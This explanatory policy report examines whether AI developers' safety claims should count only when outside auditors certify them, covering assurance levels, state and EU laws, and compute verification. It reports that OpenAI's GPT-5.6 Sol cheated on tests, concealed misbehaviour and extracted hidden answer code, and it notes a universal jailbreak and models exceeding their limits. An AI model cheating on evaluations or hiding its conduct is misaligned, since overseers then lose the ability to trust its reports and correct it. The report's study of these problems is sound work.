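One well-documented success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, testers who try 100 times have about a 61% chance of seeing no success, while someone who tries 1,000 times has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the instructions and tools they used, and an attacker may have better ones.

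OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrates the difference between finding a flaw in safeguards and certifying that they have none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that lets users get around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. However, AISI could not properly test that configuration, so its work on the earlier version could not confirm OpenAI's claim.

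An absence of bad behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model did this openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, because OpenAI would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that determining whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not usually get before a release.

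A certified-only rule is much harder to meet for a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous than for a warning that it can. A developer or critic giving the warning usually needs one example that others can reproduce. No developer could prove that a model lacks the ability, so an evaluator can realistically certify only that a team with a certain level of skill and access tried for a certain time to elicit the behavior and failed. The regulator then has to judge whether the attempt was thorough enough.

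### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, but the team is frank about what each level would miss.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still has to trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
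| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | The developer's statements, largely at face value | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; deeper technical access, samples of logs, compute records, internal safety documents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the developer is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
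| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or knows of a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

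The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The paper gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4.

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and obvious gaps between a developer's policies and its documents, but cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and can notice when a developer has reported only its favourable results, though they could still miss a secret training run. Auditors are likely to catch most concealment only at AAL-3.

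Under a certified-only rule that accepts AAL-1 certificates, the regulator would refuse to rely on the developer's word but would rely on an auditor who had largely taken that word on trust. The rule therefore has to specify which level of certificate it requires. Requiring AAL-3 today would exclude nearly every claim, while accepting AAL-1 would leave the regulator exposed to the dishonest developers it has most reason to worry about.

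Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to assume the worst, as in the adverse treatment described earlier.

By autumn 2026, METR had carried out something close to an AAL-2 audit of Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR had deep access, but it was investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

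### What outsiders can check from public documents

Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests. If they did, a regulator might not need certifiers. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and scored each on six aspects of reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, could be verified directly from the published information. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it.

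This figure measures whether people can check the claims, not whether the claims are true. If a developer runs an excellent biological weapons evaluation but keeps the questions secret for good reason, its claim fails Chaudhury's test even if the claim is accurate. A false claim would pass if the evaluation were completely described, though someone could then run the evaluation and expose the claim. The study therefore does not show that 79% of developers' claims are false, just as unsubstantiated green claims were not necessarily false.

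The study is also a small proof of concept. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from a different set of model cards and evaluation reports, and found that 38.1% of all claims but only 26.3% of safety claims were well supported. The two studies used different scales, so their percentages are not comparable, but both found that most claims lacked the support a reader would want.

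Developers could fix ambiguous wording and missing details by writing better reports, which would cost far less than an audit. A certified-only rule gives them little reason to do so, since even a well-documented claim would not count without a certificate. Outside certifiers are most useful when checking a claim requires information that a developer cannot safely publish.

### When the result depends on the scoring

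An outside evaluator with good access may still be unable to settle on a number. METR often measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

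| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring attempts that involved cheating measures something slightly different. Counting them as failures shows what the model accomplished within the rules, but may miss tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it may not have been able to do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

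METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. If a law set a limit of 24 hours, the model would pass under the standard method and fail under the other two. A regulator that received only the certified figure would not know that the outcome depended on the choice of scoring method.

METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It was sensible to give the developer's own results some weight, but a strict certified-only rule would let an outside evaluator do this and forbid a regulator from doing the same. METR also warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed none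 of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, routinely certifies scores. It keeps some of its puzzles hidden, runs models on them and publishes the verified scores. Each puzzle has a definite answer, so a computer can mark it. But the score depends on the setup. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of the puzzles within the spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it scored 53% in ARC Prize's test at a medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview.

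All three scores were accurate, but a customer who relied on the first two would have expected too much of the product. Safety tests carry the opposite risk, because an evaluator with a small budget may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. ARC Prize also has an easier job than a safety evaluator, because it certifies how a model did on certain puzzles and does not have to show that the puzzles predict harm.

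### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The table applies a certified-only rule to each of the main risk claims in the summary of that model's *System Card* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Anthropic's claim | Outside support that the summary cites | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
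| The model has capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, but not to novel ones | None; Anthropic cites its own evaluations and a comparison with Mythos 5.1 | The reassurance about novel weapons does not count |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in Anthropic's pace of development | External tests with consistent findings | The testers' own findings count, but not the claim about the threshold |
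| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | None; Anthropic refers to its own August Risk Report | Does not count |
| There is no sign that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | None; Anthropic cites its internal tests | Does not count |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | None | Does not count |
| In some tests without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated | None | Does not count either, unless the rule exempts admissions |

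The claim about novel weapons rests heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept it below the threshold. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic made that earlier judgement with some uncertainty, which applies to the newer claim too. An outsider who certified only the comparison would not have certified the earlier judgement, on which the newer claim depends.

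AISI had tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for cyber risk and found it broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*). This finding can't be used to certify that Opus 5.5 is harmless, because Anthropic says the newer model matches or beats Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card. But it does suggest a minimum level of ability for Opus 5.5, and a rule that counted only tests of the exact version would exclude that evidence.

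Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's external testers but does not link either to a particular safety claim. Over ten business days, METR gave the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assessing the model's alignment.

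METR's work therefore supports the claim about research speed but doesn't certify it. Six weeks later, METR's deeper review made the claim look less secure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that number too.

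If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.6. The central figure is just below the doubling Anthropic mentioned in September, but the range extends well above it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether she is right depends partly on which period counts as normal. METR warned that progress in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

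Anthropic's September statement may have been true, since it referred to what the company's measures showed at the time, and METR later included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. But the case shows how much more an evaluator can learn from 11 weeks with internal data than from ten days with a model, and how quickly a certificate on this subject would go out of date.

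The deeper review was harder for anyone else to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, to avoid helping other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In Chaudhury's terms, the main findings would probably count as unverifiable, although they came from an outside evaluator with unusually good access.

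METR also showed that an evaluator can give weak evidence some weight without treating it as proof. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's speed.

### What would follow for release

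Most of Anthropic's reassuring claims would not count under the rule. Whether it could still have released the model would depend on the regulator's default decision when no claims count.

If the default is to allow release, Opus 5.5 goes on sale just as it did, but the regulator has less information because it ignores uncertified claims. Anthropic also has less reason to publish its test results. If the default is to forbid release, Anthropic has to wait until outsiders certify at least the claims about weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment. The regulator could also allow release only to vetted customers until certifiers finish. Like any provisional approval, this suits only a model that the developer can still withdraw.

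Blocking a model's release would do little to reduce the danger from internal use, because a developer can use a model without selling it. METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of Anthropic's acceleration. The claims about misalignment and research speed are largely about internal use, so to control those risks, certification would have to come before a developer starts using a model internally.

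Delay can also harm safety. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it has been given. If so, each month of delay keeps customers on models that behave worse. Under a certified-only rule, the regulator could not consider this, because the claim is also uncertified. But a premature release could do far more damage than a few months with an older model, especially if the claim about novel weapons is wrong.

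Frequent model releases are a serious obstacle to certification. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and the one for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so auditors would still be studying one model when the next was ready. They could save time by certifying one model thoroughly and then checking only how its successors differ, but small differences accumulate. Ten successive 5% improvements make a model 63% better than the original. Certifiers should therefore compare each new model with the last one they audited in full, and do another full audit once the gap becomes large.

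There are also too few certifiers. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare. If five qualified teams could each complete six audits a year and 48 models needed one, 18 models would go without a certificate, however safe they were. If the teams worked for the highest bidders, those 18 would mostly belong to smaller developers.

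Certification would also be a heavier expense for small developers, as it is for small organic farms, and a regulator could similarly exempt models well behind the frontier. Company size alone is a poor test, because a small firm can remove the safeguards from a powerful model that someone else has published. The model's capabilities are a better guide, and a short outside test could often establish that they fall far below any dangerous threshold. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for such models, with wider independent testing for those near a threshold.

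## What certificates count for in current AI law

Under a certified-only rule, Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 5.5 only if the regulator allowed releases when no safety claim counted. American lawmakers have mostly avoided that question by letting developers release models based on their own safety claims. California punishes false safety claims, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit, but neither state requires a certificate for release. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluation and treats its absence as a reason for caution.

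None of the laws, promises and proposals in the table adopts a certified-only rule for developers' safety claims.

| Instrument | What a certificate changes | What happens to a claim without one |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nothing directly; the developer reports how far outsiders took part | It counts, but a false or misleading claim can bring a fine |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | It fulfils a yearly duty and puts the auditor's findings on record | It counts, but a developer that skips the audit can be fined |
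| California's SB 813, in force from January 2027 | An audit becomes evidence in a lawsuit over harm | It counts, and nobody has to get an audit |
| California's AB 1405, binding on auditors from 2029 | Registration lets an auditor sell certain audits | The developer's claim is unaffected |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | It supports the developer's own decision about risk | The developer may have to allow for extra uncertainty |
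| White House accord and developers' pledges, September 2026 | Outsiders see more, with no legal effect | No legal effect |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Taking part in government tests becomes a condition of release | Refusing the tests blocks release; a bad result does not |
| California expert report, November 2026 (proposal) | Outside testing becomes compulsory at every stage | Depends on the law that follows |

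### California's fines for false claims

SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. The report must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer may lawfully report that none did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains that this approach relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

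California's *SB 53* bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general enforces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties give uncertified claims some weight, as in the earlier example of 200 developers.

However, the largest fine is less than one day's revenue for any company the penalty covers, since a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in nearly $1.4 million a day. Lawsuits and reputational damage probably deter more lies than the fine does.

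The ban also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that runs an ordinary test, misses a dangerous ability and reports finding nothing has probably broken no rule. The fine therefore discourages developers from inventing or hiding results, but it does little to prevent honest underestimates, which a skilled outside evaluator could help catch.

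### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit them every year from 2028. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks and to assess the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than Mondaq's description of the audits as examining a model's risks and the developer's precautions. Developers set their own risk thresholds in their frameworks, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a lax framework. But the same section bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the Act therefore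 requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's safety claims were misleading.

The standard for auditors is weak. They need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but no official checks this in advance. The attorney general could later argue that an audit by an unqualified firm did not satisfy the Act, but by then the public might have relied on it for a year. The Act bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

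Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, but the developer can make them read it on site and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Officials may therefore have to accept an auditor's conclusion without seeing all the evidence behind it.

A bad audit report does not block a release. The attorney general could sue over the underlying breach, such as a developer's failure to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalties. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderately deep audit of an AI company would cost $1 million or more, so a developer expecting a damning report might find it cheaper to skip the audit and pay the first fine. However, skipping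 it would attract attention, and the fine could triple the next year.

From January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement to operate in Illinois. This is the only document it needs to operate, and it fills in the statement itself. The Act requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but no safety information, though the state agency can ask for more.

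Illinois is stricter about which federal rules it accepts in place of its own. A developer may follow designated federal rules instead of the Illinois Act only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. A federal system that relied on developers' own reports would not qualify, however accurate the reports were.

### An audit as evidence in court

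SB 813 creates a class of auditors called independent verification organisations, which California will designate if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do may be in a better legal position if someone later sues them.

As SB 813 went through the legislature, lawmakers gave certification progressively less weight in lawsuits over harm (drafts collected in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

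| Version | Effect in court |
|---|---|
| First AI draft | A certificate is a defence to liability |
| Next draft | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the other side disproves it |
| Enacted law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The first version could have ended a case even if the certifier had made a mistake. The second would probably have changed less than it seems to, because an injured person suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. Under the enacted law, the court weighs the audit alongside the other evidence. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a developer was careful or careless, and careful developers are three times as likely to have had such an audit. The audit then raises the probability that the developer was careful from 50% to 75%. An email in which managers dismissed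 a warning could easily outweigh the audit.

Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour, but finds the exact meaning of the clause unclear. An audit could also help the other side if it identified a fault that the developer never fixed, which gives developers with known problems a reason to avoid one. Going without an audit creates no liability by itself, so SB 813 does not disadvantage uncertified developers.

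The clause applies only to audits that follow a standard identified under the law, so it will have no effect until California identifies one. After that, it could matter a great deal in lawsuits. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents. In later cases of this kind, developers may want to show a court that they had hired an auditor.

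### A register for auditors

AB 1405 comes closer to a certified-only rule, but it applies to auditors rather than claims. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only a registered auditor may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An unregistered auditor who conducted one would break the law even if the work was accurate.

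Registration proves little, because the state publishes the contact details, any accreditations and the description of procedures that auditors send it with a notice that it does not endorse them. The rules for registered auditors are more useful. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the past 12 months. Their reports must also list anything within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. These disclosures would make it harder for a regulator to read more into a certificate than the auditor had established.

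An earlier draft of SB 813 covered audits that check whether a model meets minimum safety requirements under state law. The final definition covers only audits of internal controls, processes and systems. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon therefore probably won't have to register, even though its findings may matter more than an audit of the developer's procedures.

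Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September 2026, sped up both laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria for verification organisations and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. If California meets these deadlines, developers looking for their first Illinois auditor in 2028 will have a list to consult, though Illinois does not require its use.

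### Europe's allowance for missing evaluators

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about what a missing evaluation means. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The code allows two exceptions.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model on the risk in question. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The exception saves evaluators from repeating work on near-identical models, but it depends on the developer judging the similarity correctly.

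A developer can also go ahead if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable.

The second exception fits Dye's model well, because a failed search suggests that the developer had no evaluation to hide. The code therefore discounts the uncertified claim instead of ignoring it. But the developer decides how large the discount is, and it wants to release the model. It could also make its search fail by advertising on terms that few evaluators would accept.

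Developers that do not sign the code must still meet the AI Act's requirements, and they can use other adequate means to show the European Commission that they comply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, so it can check a developer's claims instead of just accepting or ignoring them.

### Promises and federal bills

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

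The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The pledge to admit embedded evaluators doesn't oblige a developer to follow their advice, so the developer could go ahead with a release that an evaluator had warned against. The main consequence would be embarrassment if the warning became public.

The VET AI Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2024, would have a government standards body write voluntary guidelines for evaluators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers of the most powerful systems to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A developer that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, so within three days the fine would reach $3 million, the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

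Even the stricter bill does not require a model to pass. It bars release by developers that refuse to take part or withhold information, but a developer that cooperates and receives a terrible result could still release its model. The government would know about the danger, but this bill alone would not give it the power to block the release.

Lawmakers have some reason to hesitate before making test results binding. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If a test wrongly failed one safe model in ten, a binding rule would block a tenth of safe models. But if a bad result could never delay a release, developers could release unsafe models that the test had correctly failed. A short suspension while a second team repeats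 the test would limit both errors.

### California's plan for compulsory verification

A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Anthropic supports the bill, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

California's expert group went further in its report of 18 November 2026, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The group proposed that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

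The group also wants California to license verification organisations and consider assigning them to developers. CalMatters quotes a METR employee who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

These proposals could lead either to a duty to be audited or to a certified-only rule. Newsom's order had asked the experts to consider outside verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file. A new law would create an audit duty like the one in Illinois if it fined developers for unverified filings but let officials use the contents. It would create a certified-only rule if it treated unverified filings, even accurate ones, as though the developer had filed nothing.

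A strict rule would fit badly with two of the group's other proposals. The group wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would leave almost no time for an outsider to confirm what happened. An emergency shutdown may be just as urgent. Officials would have to act on uncertified warnings in both cases, so any requirement for certificates should apply only to claims that a model or its safeguards are safe.

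None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills starting 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. The experts also recommend that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. A developer that wanted to avoid limits on this work would have a reason to report a low figure, so officials would need a way to check it.

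## Whether compute-use claims can be certified

Officials cannot easily check how much compute a developer has used. Every job on an AI chip consists of the same simple arithmetic, so training a forbidden model can look much like answering customers' questions. Some claims a developer might make are harder to check than others.

| Claim | Example | What a certifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
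| Ownership | "We own 100,000 of these chips and no more" | The developer has no undeclared chips |
| A particular workload | "These chips answered customers' questions last month" | The work ran as described |
| No prohibited workload | "We did not secretly train a large model" | The developer's chips, wherever they are, had no room for such a job |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four checks:

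- The work that a developer declares ran as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster (a group of chips under one owner's control).

Verifying a limit on chip ownership requires only the search for undeclared clusters, because it doesn't matter what the chips do. Verifying a claim about one workload requires only checking that the workload ran as described. Verifying that no prohibited workload ran may require all four checks, because a developer could hide the workload behind a false description, in spare capacity or in another building.

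### Adding up a month's work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which a developer shows what its chips were doing, job by job, until too little capacity is left unaccounted for to commit a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes doing this with receipts that chips would produce for each job. The developer would combine the receipts to prove what it had not done.

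The certifier first needs the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their active time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

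Suppose also that a rule forbids secret training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The chips performed 10.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so to rule out a hidden run, the developer must leave less than 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, which is under 10% of the total.

| Units of 10²⁵ FLOP | Only certified use counts | True but uncertified use also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Certified use | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Uncertified use that counts | 0 | 1.5 |
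| Remainder | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The developer behaved identically in both columns. Under the certified-only rule it fails because nobody certified 1.5 units of legitimate work.

Discounting the uncertified work would be a poor compromise. If the regulator is 95% sure of the developer's account and counts the 1.5 units at 95% of their value, about 0.9 units remain and the developer passes. But if the account is false, the chips may have had 2.4 units free. The regulator should instead consider both the 5% chance that the account is false and the harm that wrongly passing or wrongly failing the developer would do.

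A monthly test also has a loophole. A developer that leaves 0.9 units unexplained every month passes each time, but after two months it could have used 1.8 units on a single run. Large training runs often last for months, so the developer has to account for a period at least that long. Over 90 days the chips do 31 units of work, and the developer can leave only about 3% of it unexplained.

### Measuring what the chips did

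The 40% utilisation figure is itself a claim. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the equipment. In the example, each percentage point corresponds to about 0.26 units, so a developer could hide a prohibited run by understating its utilisation by four points.

One answer is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the developer used them efficiently. An honest developer can fail this test. Suppose the certifier assumes 50% utilisation, but the chips ran at 40%. Even if the developer certifies all 10.4 units, they account for only 80% of the chip-hours. At the assumed 50%, the other 20% could have produced 2.6 units. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the utilisation developers achieve, and helping less efficient developers reach it.

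Recomputation also creates a gap between the compute a developer declares and the compute its chips perform. During training, a chip often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that a developer declares as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Suppose the developer's declared training runs required 6.5 units of original work. If the chips recomputed nothing, 3.9 units are unaccounted for and the developer fails. If recomputation added half as much work again, the declared runs used 9.75 units, and the developer passes with about 0.6 unaccounted for. A certifier that accepts the developer's recomputation figure without checking it could miss three hidden runs, but one that makes no allowance for recomputation would fail an honest developer that used it.

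Inspecting the code does not fully settle the question, because the developer could run efficient code and then show the certifier a wasteful version. A rule could cap or ban recomputation, but Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient. The problem hardly arises with inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

### Inspecting sites and re-running samples

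Claims about chip ownership are the easiest to certify at a known site. Inspectors can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that inspectors could start counting chips within a year.

An outside certifier can check a workload by repeating parts of it. A developer training a model saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The certifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later one. For inference, the certifier repeats a random sample of requests.

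Repeating a random sample of the recorded work takes far less compute than repeating all of it. If each record represents the same amount of compute and a developer invented 10% of them, 29 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. However, the certifier still has to recognise a false record when it repeats the work. A developer could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Random checks would probably miss the few false joins, so the certifier also needs a test that takes little compute and can be run on every segment. A developer could also submit "training" code that only copies in results it had prepared earlier.

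Certifiers can make such tricks harder by requiring training data in a verifiably random order and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data used just before it was saved. Baker and colleagues caution that these defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks may emerge. Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work took place, so it cannot rule out another job on the same chips.

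### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data is altered but can't be used to reconstruct it. The auditor would keep the hashes and the developer would keep the data. Later, the auditor could pick a hash at random and require the developer to reproduce the matching work in a secure facility.

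According to the paper, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of its records. Compute accounting over a month can tolerate much larger errors, so it would need fewer challenges.

The design uses passive splitters to divide the light in an optical fibre, so the auditor and the developer can both watch the same signal and check the hashes without having to trust the same processor. The device also removes places to hide messages. For example, it overwrites some routing details with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and it sends data packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing.

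The paper is a design and feasibility study, and nobody has yet built the complete device. The team's Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre. They argue that the device could run at full link speed because other engineers have built similar components that do. They estimate that storing a year of outgoing data from 100,000 chips would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

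Several problems remain:

- Security experts have not yet tried to defeat the device.
- The auditor must be able to repeat the developer's work almost exactly, which is still difficult with many AI systems.
- Someone has to make sure that the cluster has no other connection to the outside world.
- The device does not limit secret messages that enter the cluster.
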